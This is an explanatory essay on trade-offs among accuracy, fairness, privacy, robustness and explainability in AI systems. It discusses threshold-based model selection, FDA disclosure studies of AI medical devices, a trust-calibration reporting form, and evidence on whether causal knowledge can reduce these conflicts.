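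Explanations can be slow and expensive to produce, and they can also reduce accuracy. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision, such as a higher income. One developer said that finding such a change takes "a very expensive search" when the model is big. Whether a delay matters depends on the job. A developer testing a system may be happy to leave it running overnight, but a customer service worker who had to wait an hour would stop using it.

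The interviews mostly suggest that a system must be accurate, compliant and easy to understand before people will use it. Evite and colleagues call these three requirements a "trilemma", but that word usually means that nobody can have all three at once, which the interviews don't establish.

### Thresholds and tradable dimensions

A dimension is *tradable* if a high score on it can make up for a low score elsewhere, as in a weighted sum. A dimension has a *threshold* if a system that scores below some level on it is rejected, however well it scores elsewhere. If the threshold is strict, scoring above it adds no further credit.

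In an invented example, a bank needs a model to flag fraudulent payments. It considers only models that score at least 90 for accuracy and have its lawyers' approval, then ranks them by the average of their scores for ease of understanding and speed.

| | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (at least 90) | 96 | 91 | 84 |
| Legal approval (required) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ease of understanding | 50 | 70 | 95 |
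| Speed | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Result | Passes, average 55 | **Passes, average 70** | Fails on accuracy |

The bank chooses K. If high scores elsewhere could offset low accuracy and the three numerical scores counted equally, L would rank first with an average of 89.7, against 77.0 for K and 68.7 for J. The threshold prevents L's speed and clarity from making up for the fraud it misses.

The result depends heavily on where the bank sets the threshold. At 92, only J would pass. At 84, L would pass and win. So a bank that sets a threshold still has to decide how much accuracy matters, just as it would if it chose weights.

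A bank can also combine the two approaches by requiring an accuracy score of 90 and giving some credit for anything above it. J scores five points higher than K on accuracy, but K averages 15 points higher on the other two dimensions. J would win only if the bank valued each extra point of accuracy at more than three points of that average.

This mixed rule probably describes the interviewees better than a strict threshold does. Some said they would accept a somewhat less accurate model if they could explain it, which makes sense only if they are willing to trade away accuracy above a minimum. Evite and colleagues' description of accuracy as "non-negotiable" is therefore too strong unless it refers to that minimum.

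### Priorities in hospitals, newsrooms and ports

THEMIS 5.0, an EU-funded project that began in October 2023, asked people in three other fields what they need from AI. Ruston McAleer and Borotis, who work for two of the organisations involved, report that the groups stressed different properties:

- Clinicians wanted high overall accuracy and a way to tell genuine medical differences between patients from bias in the model.
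- Journalists were concerned that accuracy varies between languages, which can distort research on misinformation.
- Port operators stressed robustness, meaning that a model stays reliable when conditions change. They also worried about models that favour certain ships or companies.

The journalists' concern shows that a threshold can be too coarse. A tool that checks claims in 800 English articles and 200 Romanian ones might be right 95% of the time in English and 80% in Romanian. Its overall accuracy would be 92%, enough to pass a 90% threshold, but a newsroom in Bucharest would get only 80% accuracy on Romanian articles. The project's method assesses accuracy overall, for each group, and for individual cases.

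The project is also developing a Persona Analyser, software that identifies a user's priorities and describes them in simple terms, for example that a researcher puts fairness ahead of robustness. Participants wanted such a short summary, with details on request. The summary is easy to check, but it isn't enough to choose between two models because it doesn't show how much robustness the researcher would give up for a given gain in fairness.

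The evidence from THEMIS is weaker than that from the finance interviews because these accounts don't show how many people in each group held each view. The total number of participants is also unclear, since the project's official summary, CORDIS's *Human-centered Trustworthiness Optimisation in Hybrid Decision Support*, gives it as over 270 in one place and 188 in another. Still, the differences between the groups are plausible and fit NIST's position that the right balance depends on context.

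### What makers of medical devices disclose

Companies that sell AI medical devices in the United States need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes a summary for each device. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) examined how much these summaries reveal about trustworthiness.

The researchers downloaded 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and searched them for words such as "explainability", "usability", "bias" and "repeatability". Reviewers then read each match in context to decide whether it was real evidence or only a passing mention. The search list did not include "heatmap" or "human factors", so the team also checked summaries that contained none of the listed words. They excluded 586 summaries that had no relevant evidence and analysed the other 519.

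The seven researchers on the review team scored each summary yes or no on six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for AI in healthcare. The last column of the table below is recalculated to count the excluded summaries as having no evidence.

| Principle | Examples of evidence that counted | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, estimates of uncertainty | 57.6% | 27.1% |
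| Universality | Tests at several hospitals or on outside data | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | User testing, feedback from clinicians | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Results for separate groups of patients | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | Records of data and model versions, logs | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | Highlighted image regions, influential inputs | 3.5% | 1.6% |

Salih and colleagues report percentages of only the 519 summaries left after exclusions, which makes disclosure look more common than it is. Of those 519, 24.7% had no evidence for any principle. If the exclusions were correct, the figure for all the summaries is about 65%. No summary covered all six principles, and only three covered five.

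The six don't include ordinary accuracy, so the study can't show how often companies disclosed it. They don't include coherence either, but much of the robustness evidence concerned something close to it. Companies often tested whether a device gives the same result when someone repeats a measurement, which is a form of agreement across equivalent questions.

Only five submissions used the word "explainability", but 18 devices disclosed a related method. These methods usually highlighted the part of an image that mattered or added some other generic visual display. The reviewers recorded whether a method was present, but not whether it was faithful or helpful.

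Much of the usability evidence was also general. Companies often said they had followed engineering standards such as IEC 62366, which covers usability for medical devices of all kinds. A company can follow this standard and still not know whether doctors notice when its AI is wrong. Companies less often described how clinicians interacted with the AI, how much clinicians trusted it or how it fitted into their work.

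The odds that a summary covered at least three principles hardly changed from year to year between 2021 and 2025, and they did not differ significantly between radiology devices and other devices. Over the same period, the share of summaries with fairness evidence rose from 12.8% to 33.5%, but the share with usability evidence fell from 36.2% to 16.2%.

### What a missing entry proves

A device may be easy to use, and the company may have tested it with users, even if the summary contains no usability evidence. The full application is confidential and may contain much more. Under the 510(k) route to market, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The federal rule in eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary* requires only enough detail to make the basis for a finding of equivalence understandable, which is much less than a full account of trustworthiness.

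In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that companies submit results for subgroups of patients, details of where the data came from and an explanation of how well the data represent the patients the device is meant for. A company could include all this in its application but little of it in its public summary. The draft does contain an example of a public summary with a model card, a short standard description of a model and its limits. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing this guidance is one of the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months.

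A missing entry can still be weak evidence about the device. Suppose that 60 of 100 devices have gone through user testing, and that 24 of those 60 have summaries that mention it. Of the 76 devices whose summaries don't mention user testing, 36 (47%) were tested anyway. Someone who finds no mention of testing should therefore lower her estimate that the device was tested only from 60% to 47%. If companies had to report all user testing, a missing entry would prove that no test took place. This is a good argument for the standard section on trustworthiness that Salih and colleagues want in every summary.

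The presence of evidence also proves less than it seems to, because a summary scored "yes" for fairness if it included results for separate groups, even if the results were poor. Salih and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no scores do not measure the quality of the evidence.

The study directly measures transparency in the broad sense, because a hospital that relies on the public summary can't assess what the summary leaves out. A device may be trustworthy even if the hospital has little basis for trusting it. For example, clinicians in THEMIS wanted to tell medical differences from bias, but three quarters of the 519 summaries gave them no results to start from.

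### Levels of evidence for a stated task

The Trust Calibration Maturity Model, which Steinmetz and colleagues published in 2025, is a form for reporting what is known about a system. An expert who knows the system gives a level to each of the form's five dimensions:

1. The developer has not addressed it in a way that gives users useful information.
2. The developer has taken basic steps.
3. The developer has examined it systematically.
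4. The evidence is comprehensive and takes account of people and the AI working together.

A system reaches a level only if it meets every requirement for that level. There is no overall score.

The assessor must first state the task, because good evidence about one use may be of little help in judging another. In one of the two worked examples, the user is an analyst who checks whether reports are consistent with agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. She wants ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to answer questions about nuclear science. GPT-4 is now old, but the example shows how the form works.

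| Dimension | Level | Main reason | Some requirements for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 | Test results existed for general science, not nuclear science | Systematic tests on nuclear questions, with a measure of uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | Researchers had studied them only on other subjects | Systematic measurement on nuclear questions |
| Transparency | 1 | Outsiders could not inspect the model's weights | A rough understanding of how it produces its answers |
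| Safety and security | 2 | Users could not verify the safeguards, and their questions went to OpenAI | Confidential questions and known training data |
| Usability | 3 | It had a clear interface, documentation and ways to customise it | An interface tailored to the individual analyst |

The average level is 2, which would hide that transparency is at level 1. Averaging would also treat the step from level 1 to level 2 as equal to the step from level 3 to level 4, which the definitions don't support.

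A user can treat the levels as thresholds. If the analyst required level 3 for performance and level 2 for transparency, ChatGPT would fail on both. It would pass for a curious student who accepted level 2 for performance and didn't mind about transparency. The developer can also use the form to see what to do next. Here the obstacle was partly a lack of test material, since the only public set of nuclear science questions Steinmetz and colleagues knew of had just 100.

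The form handles missing information more clearly than a yes-or-no count does. Level 1 depends on what users can learn, so a company that tests its device thoroughly but publishes nothing useful would leave users there. That would fairly describe their position even if the device were excellent.

The levels leave room for judgement, as Steinmetz and colleagues admit. They gave ChatGPT level 3 for usability, which requires established usability testing, but they cited no such test, so a stricter assessor might have given it level 2. Developers who score their own products would have a reason to be generous. Each assessment covers only one task, so a developer with several products or uses would have to fill in the form many times.

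Steinmetz and colleagues say they have found the form very useful in conversations about AI systems, but they did not test it with users. Researchers could test this by giving some analysts the levels and others only the system's test scores, then comparing how often each group follows wrong answers. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the form helps people trust a system as much as it deserves.

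## Whether causal knowledge can remove the conflicts

Weights, thresholds and evidence levels help people choose among imperfect models, but they don't remove the conflicts between dimensions. In a 2026 position paper, Binkyte and colleagues argue that developers could reduce or remove many of these conflicts by using causal knowledge. A model trained in the ordinary way learns which facts tend to occur together, but not which ones cause others. A developer who wants to make it fairer or more private therefore can't tell which of its patterns to keep.

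### Demands that a model stay the same

Binkyte and colleagues redescribe fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability as demands that a model's behaviour stay the same when something else changes. Write *D* for the data as they are and *D*ᵢ for the data after a change *i*. A model *f* meets a demand if

behaviour of *f* on *D*ᵢ ≈ behaviour of *f* on *D*, for every change *i* in some set.

Each aim has its own set of changes.

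| Aim | What changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A person's protected attribute, such as age or sex | The decision stays the same |
| Privacy | One person's record joins or leaves the training data | The trained model behaves almost the same |
| Robustness | The setting, such as the hospital | The model performs as well as before |
| Explainability | Details of the case | The output ignores irrelevant details and responds predictably to relevant ones |

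Accuracy can conflict with fairness because a model becomes more accurate by using any information that helps it predict. If older patients return to hospital more often, an accurate model will use age, or something that reveals age, which a fairness requirement may prohibit.

The proposed remedy has the developer draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. She then decides, for each path in the graph, whether the model may use that influence or must ignore it.

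This account covers only some of the conflicts between dimensions. Sparse language models lost capability because of limits on model size and computing, not because of conflicting demands of this kind. The definition of explainability also doesn't cover whether people can understand the model, since a network with billions of weights could respond to all the right details and still be impossible to follow. Binkyte and colleagues don't consider coherence or usability. Coherence across equivalent questions would fit their scheme well because it requires an answer to stay the same when the wording changes, but usability would not because it depends on what people manage to do.

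### Accuracy on records and accuracy after a change

Developers normally measure accuracy on data that resemble the training data. Binkyte and colleagues want them to pay more attention to *interventional accuracy*, which is accuracy after someone has changed part of the system that produces the data.

A model can be accurate on past records but wrong about what happens when people act on its predictions. Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* describes a well-known 1997 project to identify pneumonia patients whose risk of death was low enough for treatment at home. Hospitals routinely sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where aggressive treatment made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. If, for example, 5% of them died in intensive care but 15% would have died at home, a model that gives them a 5% risk is accurate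 on the hospital's records. But if doctors use it to send these patients home, it understates their risk by ten percentage points.

Interventional accuracy measures how well a model predicts the effects of particular changes, so someone has to say which changes matter. If the hospital only wants to forecast deaths under its existing policy, the 5% is the right number.

### A simulated hospital

To illustrate the argument, Binkyte and colleagues generated 6,000 artificial patients and trained models to predict which of them would return to hospital within 30 days. They used these variables:

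- *Age group* is the protected attribute, with about half the patients in each of two groups.
- *Laboratory result* is 0.8 units higher on average in one age group.
- *Insurance type* has two values and depends strongly on age group, so it can stand in for age.
- *Hospital* is one of three, each with its own policy, which adds 0.2, 0.8 or −0.3 to the readmission score.
- *Recording artefact* is a flaw in medical images with an average strength of 0, 1.5 or 3.0, depending on the hospital. It has no effect on readmission.

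A patient returns if the following score, plus some random noise, passes a fixed threshold:

score = 1.5 × laboratory result + 1.5 × insurance type + 0.2 × age group + hospital effect + constant

Age affects readmission by three routes. The route through the laboratory result accounts for 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points on average, and the researchers treat it as legitimate because it reflects the patient's health. They treat the route through insurance and the small direct effect as unfair. These labels are value judgements that can't be derived from the graph, and a doctor might well think the direct effect is legitimate too.

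The researchers compared five methods, training on 70% of the patients and testing on the rest.

| Method | Inputs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Age, laboratory result, artefact, insurance | Ordinary logistic regression |
| Privacy | The same four | Random noise on every input before training |
| Fairness | Laboratory result, artefact, insurance | A penalty on the gap between the age groups' average predictions |
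| Partial implicit causal | Laboratory result, artefact, insurance | Extra simulated hospitals, and copies of patients with insurance redrawn as if they belonged to the other age group |
| Causal | Laboratory result, hospital | Only the inputs that the graph marks as legitimate |

The last two methods use causal knowledge in two ways. In *explicit* use, the developer writes down all or part of the graph and builds the model to conform to it. An auditor can then trace a violation to a particular path. In *implicit* use, the developer arranges the training so that the model is likely to learn stable causes, for example by varying whatever it should ignore. Implicit use requires less knowledge but gives weaker guarantees.

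There were five measures:

- *Accuracy* was AUC, which depends only on how well a model ranks the patients by risk.
- *Fairness* was how little the prediction changed, on average, when the researchers switched a patient's insurance type and left the other inputs alone.
- *Robustness* came from training without the third hospital and testing on its patients. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. A patient with a predicted risk of 80% adds 0.04 if she returns and 0.64 if she doesn't.
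- *Privacy* was how badly an attacker did at working out a patient's insurance type from the laboratory result and the model's prediction.
- *Explainability* was the share of the variation in predictions that came from the laboratory result and the hospital.

In results averaged over five runs, the causal model came first for accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, and the partial implicit method came first for robustness. The other three methods each did well on at most two measures.

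### Why the penalty and the noise did badly

The fairness penalty depends only on the gap between the two age groups' average predictions, whatever its cause. A model that ignored insurance and gave the laboratory result its true weight would still have a gap of 1.2 points on the readmission score, and the penalty would apply to all of it. Training therefore reduced the weight on the laboratory result as well as on insurance.

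If the laboratory result had been the only input, giving it a smaller weight would not have changed the order of the patients, so AUC would have stayed the same. But the model could also use the image artefact, and the penalty did not discourage its use because the artefact is equally common in both age groups. The model came to rely more on the artefact, which lowered its accuracy and sharply reduced its explainability score.

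The privacy method fails for a different reason. It puts every input on a common scale and adds noise with twice the input's variance. The noise distorts the laboratory result, which the model needs, as much as insurance, which should stay hidden. The attacker still sees the true laboratory result, and because age affects both that result and insurance, a high result is a clue to the patient's age group and so to her insurance.

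That clue is available whichever model the hospital uses, so the predictions must explain why some models leaked more than others. Noise in training weakens a model's reliance on insurance without removing it, so the attacker still learns something extra from the predictions. She learns nothing extra from the causal model's predictions, because they depend only on the laboratory result, which she already has, and the hospital, which is unrelated to insurance.

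### How much the causal model's win proves

Much of the result follows from how the researchers set up the test. The causal model never receives the insurance type, so switching it can't change the prediction, and the fairness score will be perfect whatever the model learns. The setup also determines the model's explainability score. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that this score is "trivially" 1.0 and that a sound evaluation of explainability would need human subjects.

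They also acknowledge that fairness and privacy both depend on insurance in this simulation, so a single change improves both. They see this as a strength of the causal approach, because a developer with the graph can predict that one change will serve both aims. That is reasonable, but the shared dependence also means that the causal model's four wins are not all independent.

A different measure of fairness could have changed which model did best. The causal model's predictions still differ between age groups because the laboratory results do. If the researchers had scored the gap in average predictions, the model trained to shrink that gap would probably have done better than the causal model.

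The causal model's higher accuracy is more surprising, since it ignores insurance, which does affect readmission in these data. Switching insurance changes the score as much as a whole unit of the laboratory result. The causal model was probably more accurate because only it was given each patient's hospital, while the others had to infer it from the artefact. Binkyte and colleagues admit that this matters, and reply that a developer would include the hospital because of the causal analysis. That may be true, but plenty of developers would include it without that analysis.

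The simulation doesn't include a model that uses all four of hospital, laboratory result, insurance and age. Such a model would have everything the causal model has plus two real predictors, so with 4,200 training patients it would almost certainly be more accurate on patients from the same hospitals. Leaving out insurance reduces accuracy, just as requiring an interpretable model can. The conflict between fairness and ordinary accuracy therefore remains in the simulated hospital, but the choice of inputs hides it.

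Another limit, seen in the robustness result, is that the causal graph shows hospitals affect readmission but not how large the effect will be at a new hospital. The causal model was trained on hospitals whose policies add 0.2 and 0.8 to the score, then tested on one whose policy subtracts 0.3. The partial implicit method did better after training on four extra simulated hospitals with different artefacts.

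Finally, all the results come from one graph with one set of coefficients, and Binkyte and colleagues do not claim that the pattern would hold with others. They also tested only one kind of privacy attack. They expect that methods with formal noise guarantees would typically do better against an attacker trying to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

### Fairness and accuracy in real data

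Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, also use causal graphs, but reach a less hopeful conclusion. They calculate how much accuracy a model loses when it must ignore each path from a protected attribute to an outcome. In their simplest example, the attribute has a direct effect of size *α*, and removing it raises the average squared error by *α*²/2, so the error stays the same only if there was no direct effect.

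They then predicted salaries from 2018 US census data, with sex as the protected attribute. Removing a path never reduced the error. Accuracy fell most when they removed the indirect path through education, family status and type of work. Removing the direct effect of sex gave the best trade-off, narrowing the gap between men and women substantially with a small loss of accuracy. After similar analyses of COMPAS and credit data, they conclude that fairness and accuracy are "almost always in tension" from a causal viewpoint.

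This supports part of what Binkyte and colleagues argue. Someone who knows how much accuracy each path contributes can remove the objectionable paths that contribute little and leave the rest, which is much better than penalizing every path. This reduces the conflict but doesn't eliminate it.

The conflict between fairness and accuracy might disappear if accuracy were measured against actual crime instead of recorded arrests. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, suggest that heavy policing of Black neighbourhoods may distort the data on re-arrest. If so, a model that corrects for policing would predict crime better and recorded arrests worse. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers simulated fair outcomes for the test cases and found that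 fairness and accuracy rose together. But a court has only the recorded arrests, so it would have to rely on a theory of how policing distorts them, and the accuracy it calculated would depend on whether that theory was right.

Causal definitions of fairness can also lead to poor decisions. According to Plečko and Bareinboim, *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) showed that for a policy that satisfies such a definition, there is almost always another policy with the same gap between groups and a better result for the decision-maker. For example, an admissions office that cares about both diversity and grades might be able to drop the causal rule and improve one without reducing the other.

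### Robustness in real data

The argument that causal knowledge makes models more robust assumes that causal relationships, unlike coincidental ones, hold when circumstances change. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 tasks with real data, including hospital readmission, diabetes, income and voting. In each task they trained models on some groups or places and tested them on others, such as different regions of the United States.

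They sorted the inputs with the help of published research and, for two of the tasks, a medical practitioner. In the diabetes task, they classed education and past smoking as causes, obesity as "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also affect weight, and high blood pressure as a consequence. They then trained about 42,000 models with different selections of inputs.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every available input were the most accurate, within the margin of error, on both familiar and new groups. Models restricted to clear causes often did little more than predict the most common outcome, and their accuracy fell at least as much on new groups as that of models using every input. In all five tasks where the researchers had identified consequences of the outcome, adding these to the causal inputs improved accuracy on new groups, although theory suggests that such inputs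 are unreliable. Training methods designed to find stable causes did no better than ordinary methods that used the arguably causal inputs.

This is much stronger evidence about practice than one simulation, but it doesn't refute the theory. The theory assumes that the data include all the direct causes, and for readmission the strict list had only 5 of the 46 inputs. Models using the longer list of 42 arguable causes lost much less accuracy. In the theory, causal inputs also give the best result in the worst case, when the inputs may change drastically. Nastl and Hardt found in their own simulations that causal inputs did better only after a strong change, and the differences between American regions are apparently too mild for that.

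They mention the pneumonia case and a hospital that changed its record system in 2008 as examples where causal methods may well help. Models trained on the hospital's raw records became much less accurate after the change, while models trained on measurements that experts had grouped by clinical meaning kept most of their accuracy. A developer who expects such a change has more reason to seek causal knowledge than one who expects conditions to stay similar.

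### When nobody knows the graph

Explicit causal methods need a causal graph, which real data don't include. Binkyte and colleagues call this the main limitation of such methods, because a wrong arrow can make a model ignore useful variables or rely on ones it should exclude. Suppose the simulated insurance type affected readmission because one insurer paid for home visits. A developer whose graph treated insurance type only as a stand-in for age would discard useful medical information.

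Software that infers causal graphs from data is not yet a dependable substitute. In tests by Nastl and Hardt, such programs rarely identified any causes. One listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) proposes an approach that needs only a graph of how groups of variables affect each other. Such a graph is easier to estimate, but a group that mixes legitimate and unfair influences would bring back the original problem.

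Implicit methods don't require drawing the causal graph, but they make their own assumptions. If every hospital in the training data has the same misleading pattern, a model will learn it as though it were a stable cause. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) also describes cases where balancing the data, so that a protected attribute and an outcome were no longer correlated, produced models that were not fair, robust or optimal.

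Even a perfect causal graph would leave some disputes open. Binkyte and colleagues accept that stronger privacy often makes a model less useful, and that people may object to a decision even when it is based on a genuine cause. For example, an insurer's customers might think it unfair to charge poor districts more, even if the insurer shows that postcode affects flood risk. Binkyte and colleagues say that causal analysis shows where such conflicts come from, but people still have to make the choice.

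A complete causal graph is infeasible for large language models, so causal knowledge has to enter mostly through the training data and later adjustments. For example, a developer might change "he" to "she" in a request for a recommendation letter and train the model to write an equally strong one. Many researchers think it is more practical to keep improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. Binkyte and colleagues reply that implicit or partial causal methods are feasible and use data efficiently, but their experiment involved only small models with a few inputs.

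They cite a result showing that, under certain conditions, an agent that performs well across many different environments must have learned a causal model of the world. They take this as evidence that robustness depends on causal knowledge. A supporter of scaling could use the same result to argue that a large model with varied enough training would acquire that knowledge without anyone drawing a causal graph.
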